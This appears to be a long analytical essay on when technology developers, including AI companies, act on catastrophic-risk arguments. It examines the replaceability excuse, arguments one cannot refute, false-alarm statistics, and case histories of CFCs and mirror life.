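Legal liability and delayed payments cannot explain why someone would risk human extinction. A developer's own death would be a tiny fraction of the total loss, but that person would lose everything, so for them sL is about as large as it can be. Some developers may think the benefits they expect, such as cures for disease, justify a large risk. But many of those who put the risk at 10% or more also say they would prefer the whole industry to slow down, and their beliefs about competitors explain this better than the borne share does.

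A developer might think that its own AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. It might also think that if it stopped, there would be a 90% chance of a more careless rival taking its place, and that the rival's AI would have a 20% chance of causing extinction. Stopping would then leave an 18% risk, while continuing and keeping the rival out would leave 10%. If critics proved that both AIs were twice as dangerous, these risks would rise to 36% and 20%. The difference would grow from 8 percentage points to 16, giving the developer a stronger reason to continue.

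This reasoning, a version of which Anthropic uses, depends on two beliefs about the rival. The first is that the rival would be less careful than the developer. If it would be just as careful, stopping leaves a risk of 9%, slightly lower than the risk of continuing. The second is that the developer's own project keeps the rival from building its AI. Competition seldom makes rivals drop out, and it may make them hurry. If the rival is 90% likely to build its AI either way, going ahead adds a second source of danger, and the total risk is about 26%, compared with 18% if the developer stops.

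Economists disagree about whether a high enough risk would end a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who are already racing to build AGI and who gain almost nothing by coming second. A catastrophe would harm both players equally whoever caused it, so the harm counts equally against going ahead and abstaining, and cancels out of each player's decision. In the threshold model this corresponds to q = 1, where abstaining prevents none of the harm. Tan also finds that the larger the catastrophe, the wider the range of conditions in which both players go ahead even though they expect to lose by doing so.

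Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first, each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their players decide before the race begins, whereas Tan assumes the rival will accelerate. Gan describes a third model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which high risk rules out endless racing, but holding back is harder to sustain if players can hide their progress. A strong risk argument is therefore more likely to change developers' decisions if it reaches all the competitors and each can check what the others are doing. Governments face the same problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

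### Is it true that someone else would do it?

When one company stops making a product, another sometimes takes its place. In the early 2000s 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, said it would stop making the chemical, and DuPont started making it itself. When several companies have the necessary knowledge and customers are waiting, a developer that withdraws may achieve little and lose its influence over how the others proceed.

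But replacement is often slower or less complete than the argument implies. If a rival needs two more years to develop the technology, people can use that time to study the danger or pass a law. Developers have also abandoned some technologies despite strong incentives to continue, so nobody can assume that q is always close to 1.

The belief is also convenient, since it lets people do what they already wanted to do. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) reports an experiment in which every trade earned the participants money but cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only a single unit, so refusing to trade saved donations, and 16% tried to trade even when the gain was tiny. In another, 83% tried to trade for a similarly tiny gain because any trader could supply the whole market and so easily replace anyone who refused.

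Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in both markets, so replaceability had not changed their moral views. A few selfish people were not responsible for the result either, because the researchers found the same thing in groups whose members all cared about the donations to a typical degree. After trading, participants in the larger markets also underestimated how much others cared about the donations. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports more hopeful results, which are consistent with the idea that a clear social norm limits the use of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. The stakes in both studies were small, and a company director has obligations to shareholders as well as moral concerns.

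A developer's belief that it is replaceable can also be self-fulfilling. If every developer continues because it expects the others to, each expectation proves correct, even if all of them would rather stop. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on such a bomb, and according to Bostrom et al. this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

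One way to test whether a developer means the argument is to ask whether it would support a rule that inspectors could enforce on all its competitors. Such a rule would bring q close to zero, so a developer that continues only because others would replace it should welcome the rule. If it opposes the rule, it must have another reason. That reason may be good, such as large benefits to users or doubt that inspectors could detect violations, but the developer then has to defend it instead.

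## When it is reasonable to set aside an argument one cannot refute

Some developers set a risk argument aside because they think its conclusion is false, although they cannot say where the reasoning goes wrong. This can be reasonable, even though critics often see it as an evasion. Clever people can make a persuasive case for almost anything, so a company that stopped whenever it could not answer an argument would give control of its work to whoever argued best, and people would lose useful products for no good reason.

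Most people already set aside some arguments they cannot refute. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, because a runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Few people can say exactly what is wrong with this argument, but that should not make them doubt that runners finish races.

### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

The philosopher G. E. Moore replied this way to Bertrand Russell's argument for scepticism about everyday knowledge. Moore was more certain that he had a hand than of any premise a sceptic could offer. He therefore concluded that one of Russell's premises must be false, and he suspected it was the claim that inductive reasoning never gives certain knowledge.

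If an argument is valid, its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Anyone who doubts the conclusion must therefore have at least as much doubt about the premises in total. Suppose a risk argument has four premises, and a developer thinks each is 95% likely to be true. Its doubts add up to 20%, so it must give the conclusion a probability of at least 80%. A developer that gives the conclusion a probability of only 1% must have doubts that total at least 99%, so it must think at least one of the four premises is no more than about 75% likely.

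Moore's reply is very strong when an argument's conclusion contradicts something as well established as the existence of motion. The safety of a new technology rarely has that much support. Sceptics about AI catastrophe can point out that past technologies have rarely caused catastrophes, but this is much weaker evidence than we have for motion.

### Fantl's defence of closed minds

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, applies similar reasoning to controversial questions. On his definition, being open-minded towards an argument requires a willingness to become less confident if, after careful study, every step seems compelling and no flaw turns up. He argues that people sometimes should not be open-minded in this sense:

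1. A person can know that a claim is false even after studying an argument for it that seems flawless to them.
2. If they know the claim is false, they also know that the argument for it is misleading.
3. People should act on what they know. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should refuse to drink it. Someone who knows that an argument is misleading should, in ordinary circumstances, refuse to let it change their mind.
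4. They should therefore disregard the argument, even if they never find the flaw.

Step 1 is the most controversial. Fantl supports it with a point from another philosopher, Tom Kelly. When people cannot find a flaw in an argument, either the argument is right or they have missed a flaw. If their own belief has strong support, the second is often more likely, so keeping the belief can be a form of modesty.

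Step 2 seems to permit far too much. If a detective knows that Tom stole a book, she apparently also knows that any later evidence of his innocence will be misleading, and can ignore it. The usual answer is that strong new evidence can destroy her knowledge that Tom is guilty, and with it her knowledge that the evidence is misleading. Fantl accepts this answer but thinks it applies mainly to surprising evidence. On controversial questions, people should expect clever arguments for both sides, so meeting one often does little to undermine what they know.

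In one of his examples, a surgeon tells a patient that she has broken a bone in her wrist. She then sees her X-ray at the office of her employer's doctor, with a note that says "No visible fracture". She cannot read X-rays, but the note should make her less sure that the bone is broken, because she would not expect such a note if it were. If she had known beforehand that this doctor would produce evidence against a fracture whatever the truth, she could largely ignore the note. Likewise, a developer can learn less from a campaigner who objects to every product than from an engineer who has never objected before.

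### How ignorance can help

How much an apparently flawless argument should move people depends on how good they are at spotting bad ones. Let M mean that the argument is misleading, and AF that it appears flawless to someone who has studied it. By Bayes' rule,

P(M | AF) = P(M) × P(AF | M) / P(AF)

A novice may find misleading arguments flawless as often as good ones. P(AF | M) then equals P(AF), and the argument should not change the novice's mind. Fantl gives the example of people who don't believe in telepathy and read a statistical review of experiments that seem to demonstrate it. If they know little about statistics, they would probably find no flaw in the review even if it were wrong. He concludes that a person can often retain knowledge despite a counterargument that relies on evidence or methods they are not competent to judge.

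Experts do not have this excuse. Suppose a novice and an expert are both 95% sure that a risk argument is misleading, and neither can find a flaw in it. If the novice would fail to find a flaw in 60% of arguments, whether good or misleading, the novice should remain 95% sure. If the expert would fail to find a flaw in 90% of good arguments but only 5% of misleading ones, the expert should be only about 51% sure. Fantl agrees that experts should take arguments they cannot fault more seriously than novices do, although experts will also face fewer such arguments, because they can usually find the flaw.

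### Objections from Ballantyne and McCormick

Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees that people can sometimes dismiss an argument without finding its flaw, but disagrees about why. He imagines someone reading an article in which industry-funded scientists deny that anyone has established a link between smoking and cancer. The reader can dismiss the article because they know what informed experts have concluded and why the scientists might be biased, but being bad at statistics would not justify dismissing it.

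Fantl also thinks people can know a claim is false because its falsity is so obvious to them. Ballantyne replies that an amateur's sense of what is obvious is unreliable because it developed without enough exposure to the evidence. He adds that amateurs should find their lack of expertise "cold comfort", since becoming experts might have required them to change their minds. People also often cannot tell whether they know something or only think they do.

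Fantl replies that an amateur who knows the conclusion is false can presume that an expert would find the flaw. He also points out that a rule can be correct even if people misapply it. The rule against firing a loaded gun at someone is correct, even though people are sometimes wrong about whether a gun is loaded. These replies defend his principle, but they give little help to people in a dispute, who need to find out whether they know they are right.

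Ballantyne's test is easier to use, and it gives AI companies little support. Many AI researchers outside the companies take the danger of human extinction seriously, so nobody can cite an expert consensus that it is negligible. The companies also have an obvious financial reason to play it down.

McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, accepts that people rarely have to be open-minded about claims they know are false. She objects to Fantl's further view that they often should not discuss such claims at all. If a friend who has lost a job starts to believe in the QAnon conspiracy theory, she thinks one can listen, ask how this happened and hope to change the friend's mind, without pretending to be open to the theory. Fantl grants that this can work, but says it takes unusual charm to avoid both deceit and condescension. A company that is certain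 its critics are wrong has an easier task, because it can explain why in a published reply that nobody will expect to be neutral.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

Psychologists use the term "learned helplessness" for the way people and animals stop trying after repeated failures. The blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, recommends a similar response to arguments. A friend in business had complained that he could not find job applicants with the basic skill of believing a valid argument. Alexander thinks many people are better off without that skill. He had read unorthodox histories of the ancient world and found them convincing, then the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Since he would have been convinced whoever was right, his conviction was not evidence for any of the arguments, and he decided to trust the professional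 historians.

This argument only requires people to recognise that they cannot tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, whereas Fantl's requires them to know that a conclusion is false. Its advice is sound for a politician or an investor with no technical training, provided they have something reliable to fall back on. Alexander could defer to historians, but experts on a new technology may disagree among themselves.

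People who follow this advice must be as wary of persuasive arguments for building a technology as they are of arguments against it. Drug regulators, for example, normally require trials before they approve a drug, however persuasive the company's theory of why it should be safe and effective.

### Why developers have less of an excuse

Developers are often experts on their own technology, so they have less reason than amateurs to assume that an argument contains a flaw they cannot see. They still have some reason, since an engineer who trains language models has no special training in predicting catastrophes. But a company can hire people with the relevant expertise, which most amateurs cannot do.

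Developers also benefit from disbelieving risk arguments. Fantl is inclined to think it is sometimes acceptable to discount an argument because the people making it are biased. A developer should be just as suspicious of its own feeling that an argument must be wrong, because motivated reasoning can produce that feeling whether or not the argument is good.

The most serious difficulty is that Fantl's defence covers only people who know that the conclusion is false. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% does not know this. It may be right to leave its estimate at 10% after reading a new argument, but it still has to decide whether a 10% risk is acceptable. Under the threshold model, a much smaller probability can be a reason to stop. Even the novice who was right to remain 95% sure faced a 5% chance that the argument was correct.

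High stakes make the necessary knowledge harder to obtain. Fantl discusses the philosopher Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who seems to know that a patient's left kidney has to come out, but who should still check the records before operating. Fantl denies that this refutes his principle, but he allows that people may need stronger evidence to know something when more is at stake. If so, a developer needs much better evidence to know that its product will not kill millions of people than to know that it will sell.

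### Counting false alarms

A developer might instead dismiss a warning because similar warnings have been wrong before. Fantl hopes some version of this reasoning works but fears it would discredit too much, since many scientific arguments that once looked flawless have also proved misleading. He adds that people who tend to fear new technology may be too easily persuaded that a new device is dangerous. If most past warnings had been false, a developer would have good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk.

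Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched for health and environmental regulations that somebody had called an over-reaction, and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", meaning 67–95%, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, list every case with its classification:

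| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin and a disease of maize. Regulators required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but later research indicated that it does not affect people in the same way. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

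Their count does not support such a broad conclusion. It measures how often regulators acted on false warnings, whereas a developer wants to know how often warnings are false. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many parents into refusing the vaccine. It is missing from the list of false alarms only because health agencies did not act on it.

Regulators usually demand strong evidence before they act, which Hansen and Tickner suggest is one reason they found so few false alarms. Their finding therefore does not show that regulators would rarely be wrong under a lower standard of proof. The right standard also depends on how the answer will be used. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, considers it more appropriate to avoid false claims of harm in pure science, partly because nobody needs protection there. That reason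 does not apply to a product people are about to use.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticises how Hansen and colleagues identified real risks. According to Cox, they sometimes called a risk real because a company had contaminated its own product, or because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions about exposure. Such criteria can classify even a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that the judgements are partly subjective, and say they tried to make their method transparent so others could repeat the analysis.

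The choice of cases matters as much as the criteria. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and articles, several by opponents of regulation. A climate sceptic's opinion piece in The Gazette describes a rival list of 26 alarms, which the sceptic and a colleague chose because they considered them analogous to the alarm about global warming. They judged all 26 false. The opinion piece classes mercury in fish as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner's table classes it as a real risk.

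Neither list is a fair sample of warnings, so a developer cannot use either to estimate how likely the next warning is to be right. Still, if the 28 risks classed as real were real, despite Cox's criticism, then about a third of the warnings that people had singled out as over-reactions were correct. That is too many to justify dismissing a warning without reading it. However, the cases mostly concern pollution, food and medicine, so they provide little evidence about arguments that predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

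### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner report that scientists expected it to return the next winter because dangerous strains typically appeared at low levels late in one season and spread widely in the next, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, and the next was due in 1977.

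In March, a member of the government's vaccine advisory committee suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few other members considered this during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine after those signs appeared would take too long. By some accounts, the full committee never discussed the suggestion. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom had minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely, but the programme went ahead.

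About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine. By mid-December the government knew of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, so officials suspended the programme. The pandemic did not occur. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

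Even so, Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly wrong when Ford made it, and a rough calculation supports them. Six deaths among 40 million people would correspond to 30 among 200 million. The 1968 influenza pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. If vaccinating everyone would have prevented even a tenth of the deaths in a similar pandemic, it would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of that pandemic was above about 1%. The early count of deaths may have been too low, and the calculation leaves out the program's cost and the injuries. But a false alarm does not prove that people should have ignored the warning. Officials in 1976 made a more avoidable mistake by giving so little attention to storing the vaccine, which would have let them prepare without exposing anyone to its side effects.

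### What a developer should be able to say

Fantl holds that people can know an argument fails without being able to say which premise is false. That may be enough for a private belief, but a developer that is wrong about a risk can harm people who never agreed to take it. Those people have good reason to ask for more than the developer's statement that it is not convinced.

The developer could start by naming the premise it doubts and estimating how likely that premise is to be true. Others could then check whether its doubts are large enough to justify the low risk it claims. Rohin Shah's reply about short training runs was of this kind, and anyone who relies on it has to reconsider once the runs become much longer.

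A developer could also say what evidence would change its mind, who will look for that evidence, and when. The makers of leaded petrol and Mark Zuckerberg both asked for clear evidence of harm, but such evidence would take years to collect, and people would go on using their products in the meantime. Naming the evidence is useful only if somebody has the money and the duty to look for it before most of the harm is done.

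Nobody could do all this for every critic. Martin Luther King wrote, in a passage Fantl quotes, that answering all the criticism he received would leave him "no time for constructive work". But a developer can reasonably answer most arguments briefly and still give a full answer to the few that its own experts cannot refute and think may well be right.

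## Cases in which developers did stop, and what moved them

Some developers have responded to a warning by dropping the project. Nobody knows how often this happens, because projects that end early leave few records. The claim that risk arguments rarely change decisions rests mostly on famous cases, which are a poor sample.

### The selection problem

A case usually becomes famous only if the developer went ahead and the warning proved right. The public learned what DuPont's executives knew about PFOA, and what Meta's staff wrote about Instagram, because people sued. If DuPont had given up PFOA in 1984, there would have been no lawsuits, and historians would probably never have seen the memo about the meeting.

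Historians can greatly overestimate how often developers ignore warnings, because abandoned projects are less likely to leave a record than projects that cause famous harm. Suppose developers receive 1,000 serious warnings and drop the project in half of the cases. Of the 500 projects that continue, 50 do enough harm to become famous. Of the 500 that end, five leave a record that a historian happens to find. The historian then has 55 cases, and developers ignored the warning in 50 of them, or 91%, although the true figure is 50%.

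Adding abandoned projects to the list would not solve the problem. Developers give up most projects for reasons unrelated to any warning, such as cost. Studies of abandoned AI systems mostly cover systems that were already in use, so they miss plans that were dropped earlier.

### Looking for the missing cases

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people can sometimes hold back a technology even when the incentives to develop it are strong. Her examples included human cloning, geoengineering and several kinds of medical research, which people have avoided or greatly slowed despite their potential value.

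Some readers doubted that Grace's examples applied to AI companies, which expect to make a fortune. They replied that most of these companies were spending very little on safety, and that a company that will not spend a small part of its profits on a danger is unlikely to give up its whole business because of it. They thought critics should first ask for smaller things, such as access for safety testing, and produce more convincing evidence.

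AI Impacts has also collected cases systematically. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. These are cases in which developers with a small borne share stopped anyway. The group has investigated three, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises:

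- Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
- Nuclear power has faced bans in some countries and costly rules in others. In the United States, safety oversight has made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

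The group says its main uncertainty is who was really tempted. A cooler planet would benefit nearly everyone, but no company could charge them all for it. So society may have given up trillions of dollars even though no single decision-maker gave up very much.

The project also set out to find restraint, so its list, like the list of famous disasters, is a poor guide to how often restraint happens. In two of the three cases, the people who said no were mostly regulators, ethics boards and voters rather than the developers. AI Impacts points out that regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so their caution is weak evidence of how a company would behave. The restraint was also not always wise. The summary calls public support for the current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken".

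Restraint can also be fragile. A taboo discouraged research on geoengineering for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven further candidates that the group had not investigated. The first is chlorofluorocarbons, whose largest maker stopped producing them only after fourteen years of argument.

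### Chlorofluorocarbons

General Motors laboratories developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s, as they had leaded petrol. CFCs were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators and later in aerosol cans, foam and electronics cleaning. By the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

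In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that almost all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them and published the argument in *Nature* in 1974:

1. CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere.
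2. Intense ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine.
3. Chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and emerges unchanged:

   Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

   ClO + O → Cl + O₂

4. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy a large number of ozone molecules.
5. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would let more of it reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

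According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont and its competitors responded by paying $3–5 million for university research, and DuPont asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont officials also promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

In 1975 Johnson Wax, one of DuPont's customers, announced that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols. Other makers of household goods followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then moved to end most aerosol uses, a step that DuPont attributed in a later position statement to "concern over this hypothesis". Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so an argument, together with the public alarm it caused, had changed decisions within about a year. But switching propellants was fairly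 easy for companies that sold household goods rather than CFCs.

Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. By the late 1970s DuPont's chemists had identified several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs, and if DuPont alone had stopped selling them, customers could have bought them from its competitors. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to 2–4%, from 16% a few years earlier, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. The lower estimates gave it some scientific reason to relax, but without that research, giving up CFCs would still be expensive if the estimates rose again.

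In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far larger than anyone had predicted. Researchers disagreed about whether chlorine had caused it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted. DuPont announced that September that it would support international limits.

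Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also saw a commercial opportunity. The two main CFCs had made little money since the aerosol market collapsed. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. But there would be no market for them unless governments restricted CFCs everywhere. An international rule would also bind European producers, which had kept selling CFCs for aerosols after the American producers stopped.

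The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve production of CFCs by about the end of the century. DuPont supported it but still saw no need to stop making them altogether. *Du Pont*, a case study by critics of the company, quotes DuPont's testimony to Congress that year, which said there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". In February 1988, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. The chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, though he repeated the 1975 promise.

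Later that month an international panel, whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Aircraft measurements had also linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. McFarland and Steed told their director that CFC production had to fall almost to zero. Senior managers agreed within days, and on 24 March, three weeks after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

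A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had mentioned money that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, since the company had been preparing for a world without CFCs since 1986 and one vice-president wanted to announce first and get the credit. Both accounts may be right. DuPont's commercial position explains why the new measurements met so little resistance, but it hardly changed between 4 and 24 March, so the measurements and the tougher rules that were sure to follow best explain the timing.

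DuPont's 1975 promise helped in that it specified what kind of evidence would change the company's decision, and by 1988 DuPont employed people who could recognise that evidence. But DuPont alone judged whether the condition had been met, and CFCs accumulated in the atmosphere while it waited.

The phase-out was slow, too. *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* (Los Angeles Times) reported that substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away, and DuPont at first gave no timetable. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, then committed the company to finishing by the turn of the century. In 1991, after worse findings about the ozone layer, DuPont brought the date forward to 1996 (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*). Again, the firms with an easy alternative moved faster. Makers of foam food containers agreed, a month after DuPont's announcement,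 to switch by the end of the year (Los Angeles Times, *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*).

### Mirror life

Mirror life is a much purer example of an argument changing a decision, because scientists gave up something that has never existed. Many molecules in living things could take either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but all known life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Some biologists hoped to build a bacterium in which every molecule was reversed, partly to learn how life works and partly because mirror molecules last longer in the body and might make good drugs.

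The same property makes mirror bacteria dangerous. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, work largely by recognising molecular shapes, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. If one escaped and could feed itself, it might spread through people, animals and plants, and nobody would know how to remove it.

Scientists had noticed this danger long before they acted on it. Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* warning that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Smith's *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject cites a similar comment in WIRED in 2010. These passing remarks, though correct, did not affect funding decisions. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that planned to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported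 related work.

Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, was a member of the American team. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that enthusiasm faded as synthetic biologists described their goal to scientists in other fields, including people who study how bacteria evolve. Adamala told Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that no single person had talked her out of it and that the change was "very gradual".

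On 12 December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, called in *Science* for a halt to work on creating mirror bacteria. Several had worked towards mirror life themselves but abandoned their plans. They also released a 299-page technical report. They concluded that they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", as quoted in a news story reproduced in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

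The group asked other scientists to look for mistakes. Sebastian Oehm, one of the report's contributors, told Zadeh that an error would have been wonderful news but that nobody had found one. Some scientists disagree with the conclusion. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks a mirror organism would find little to eat and lose to natural competitors. Oehm replies that some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so the bacteria could grow slowly, and that slow growth is enough if nothing kills them.

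The argument has been disputed but not rebutted, and its claim about immune systems is less certain than the warning may suggest. Ireland reports that simulations support the fear that few antibiotics would work, but that there is less evidence on whether the immune system would fail to detect the bacteria. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, wants researchers to test this experimentally without bringing anyone closer to making the organism.

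A statement from the February 2025 meeting at Asilomar held that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This reverses the Kehoe rule by making the developer prove safety. By April, 96 experts had signed. Several American funders then said they would not pay for such work, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges, as a step towards stronger action by governments.

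Official bodies went further in 2026. In February the World Health Organization published questions and answers on the danger of mirror organisms, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). In March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for clear red lines and warned, in a brief published by United Nations University, that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. In July the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to the policy on dangerous gain-of-function research published by ASPR, part of the health department. Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet banned the work by law, and that scientists disagreed about whether it was time for a ban.

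### Why mirror life was easier to give up

Adamala and her co-authors believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. In terms of the threshold model, almost everything favoured stopping. The benefit, B, was small and distant, because most experts thought success was 10 to 30 years away. There was no product to withdraw, and a $4 million grant was tiny compared with a business like Freon. Adamala and the other developers could continue to build ordinary synthetic cells or make mirror molecules for medicine. Any harm from mirror bacteria would also have affected them along with everyone else.

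Few laboratories had the skills to build the organism, so one that stopped could not easily be replaced. Once most of the people who might have built it had signed the warning, none of them could plausibly say that a rival was about to do it anyway. They also heard the argument from colleagues who were giving up their own plans, as biologists had in 1974.

The warning also had financial backing. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organised the investigation and later meetings, received support from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that spends heavily on preventing global catastrophes. Zadeh suggests that this connection partly explains why a remote danger got so much attention. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, complains that such "doomsday" scenarios distract from measurable threats. The critics of leaded petrol had no comparable organisation to help them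 develop their concerns into a 299-page case.

Scientists have given up little so far, because they have largely agreed to forgo something that nobody could make. Decisions about the steps towards mirror organisms are harder. Many scientists want a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that makes proteins in cells, which could speed up the discovery of new drugs. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade working towards one and has argued in *Nature* against hasty bans. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who supports the halt, says a mirror ribosome would make the estimate of 10 to 30 years obsolete. He can imagine a drug company one day promising that its mirror organisms will never escape.

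### Comparing the cases

The table separates the two main arguments about recombinant DNA, because biologists acted on only one of them.

| Case | Argument made | Rebutted? | Decision changed | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | No | 1925, for a year; phase-out from the 1970s | Workers' deaths and city bans; later, catalytic converters and regulation |
| Recombinant DNA: infection | 1971 | Largely, by tests in the late 1970s | 1971 in one laboratory; 1974 generally | Warnings from colleagues |
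| Recombinant DNA: weapons | By 1975 | No | Never | – |
| CFCs | 1974 | No; weaker in the early 1980s, confirmed by 1988 | 1975 for some aerosols; 1988 at DuPont | Public alarm; later, the ozone hole, expected regulation, substitutes and new measurements |
| Gain-of-function research | 2011 | No, but disputed | 2012, 2014 and 2026 | Public controversy, laboratory accidents, then new officials after Covid-19 |
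| Instagram's cosmetic filters | 2018 | No, but disputed | 2019, until 2020; 2026 for teenagers, if courts approve | Press criticism; later, lawsuits |
| Mirror life | 1992 in brief; 2024 in full | No, but disputed | By 2024 | Conviction among the would-be developers |

These cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show that developers rarely stop. They do fit the narrower claim that an argument alone rarely moves developers who are already committed to a product. DuPont, Meta and the makers of leaded petrol were all in that position when the warning came, and none of them made a lasting change until something besides the argument put pressure on them. The biologists who gave up mirror life, or postponed their work on recombinant DNA, had nothing on the market. Johnson Wax is a partial exception, because it changed a product it was already selling in response to a theory, although its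 customers were worried and it had other propellants.

The history of CFCs gives the best evidence that substitutes matter. Companies faced the same argument at the same time, but those with a ready alternative acted within months, while DuPont took years. A substitute is not enough on its own, however. Alcohol and benzene could have replaced at least some leaded petrol in the 1920s, and DuPont set aside its own CFC substitutes while CFCs still sold.

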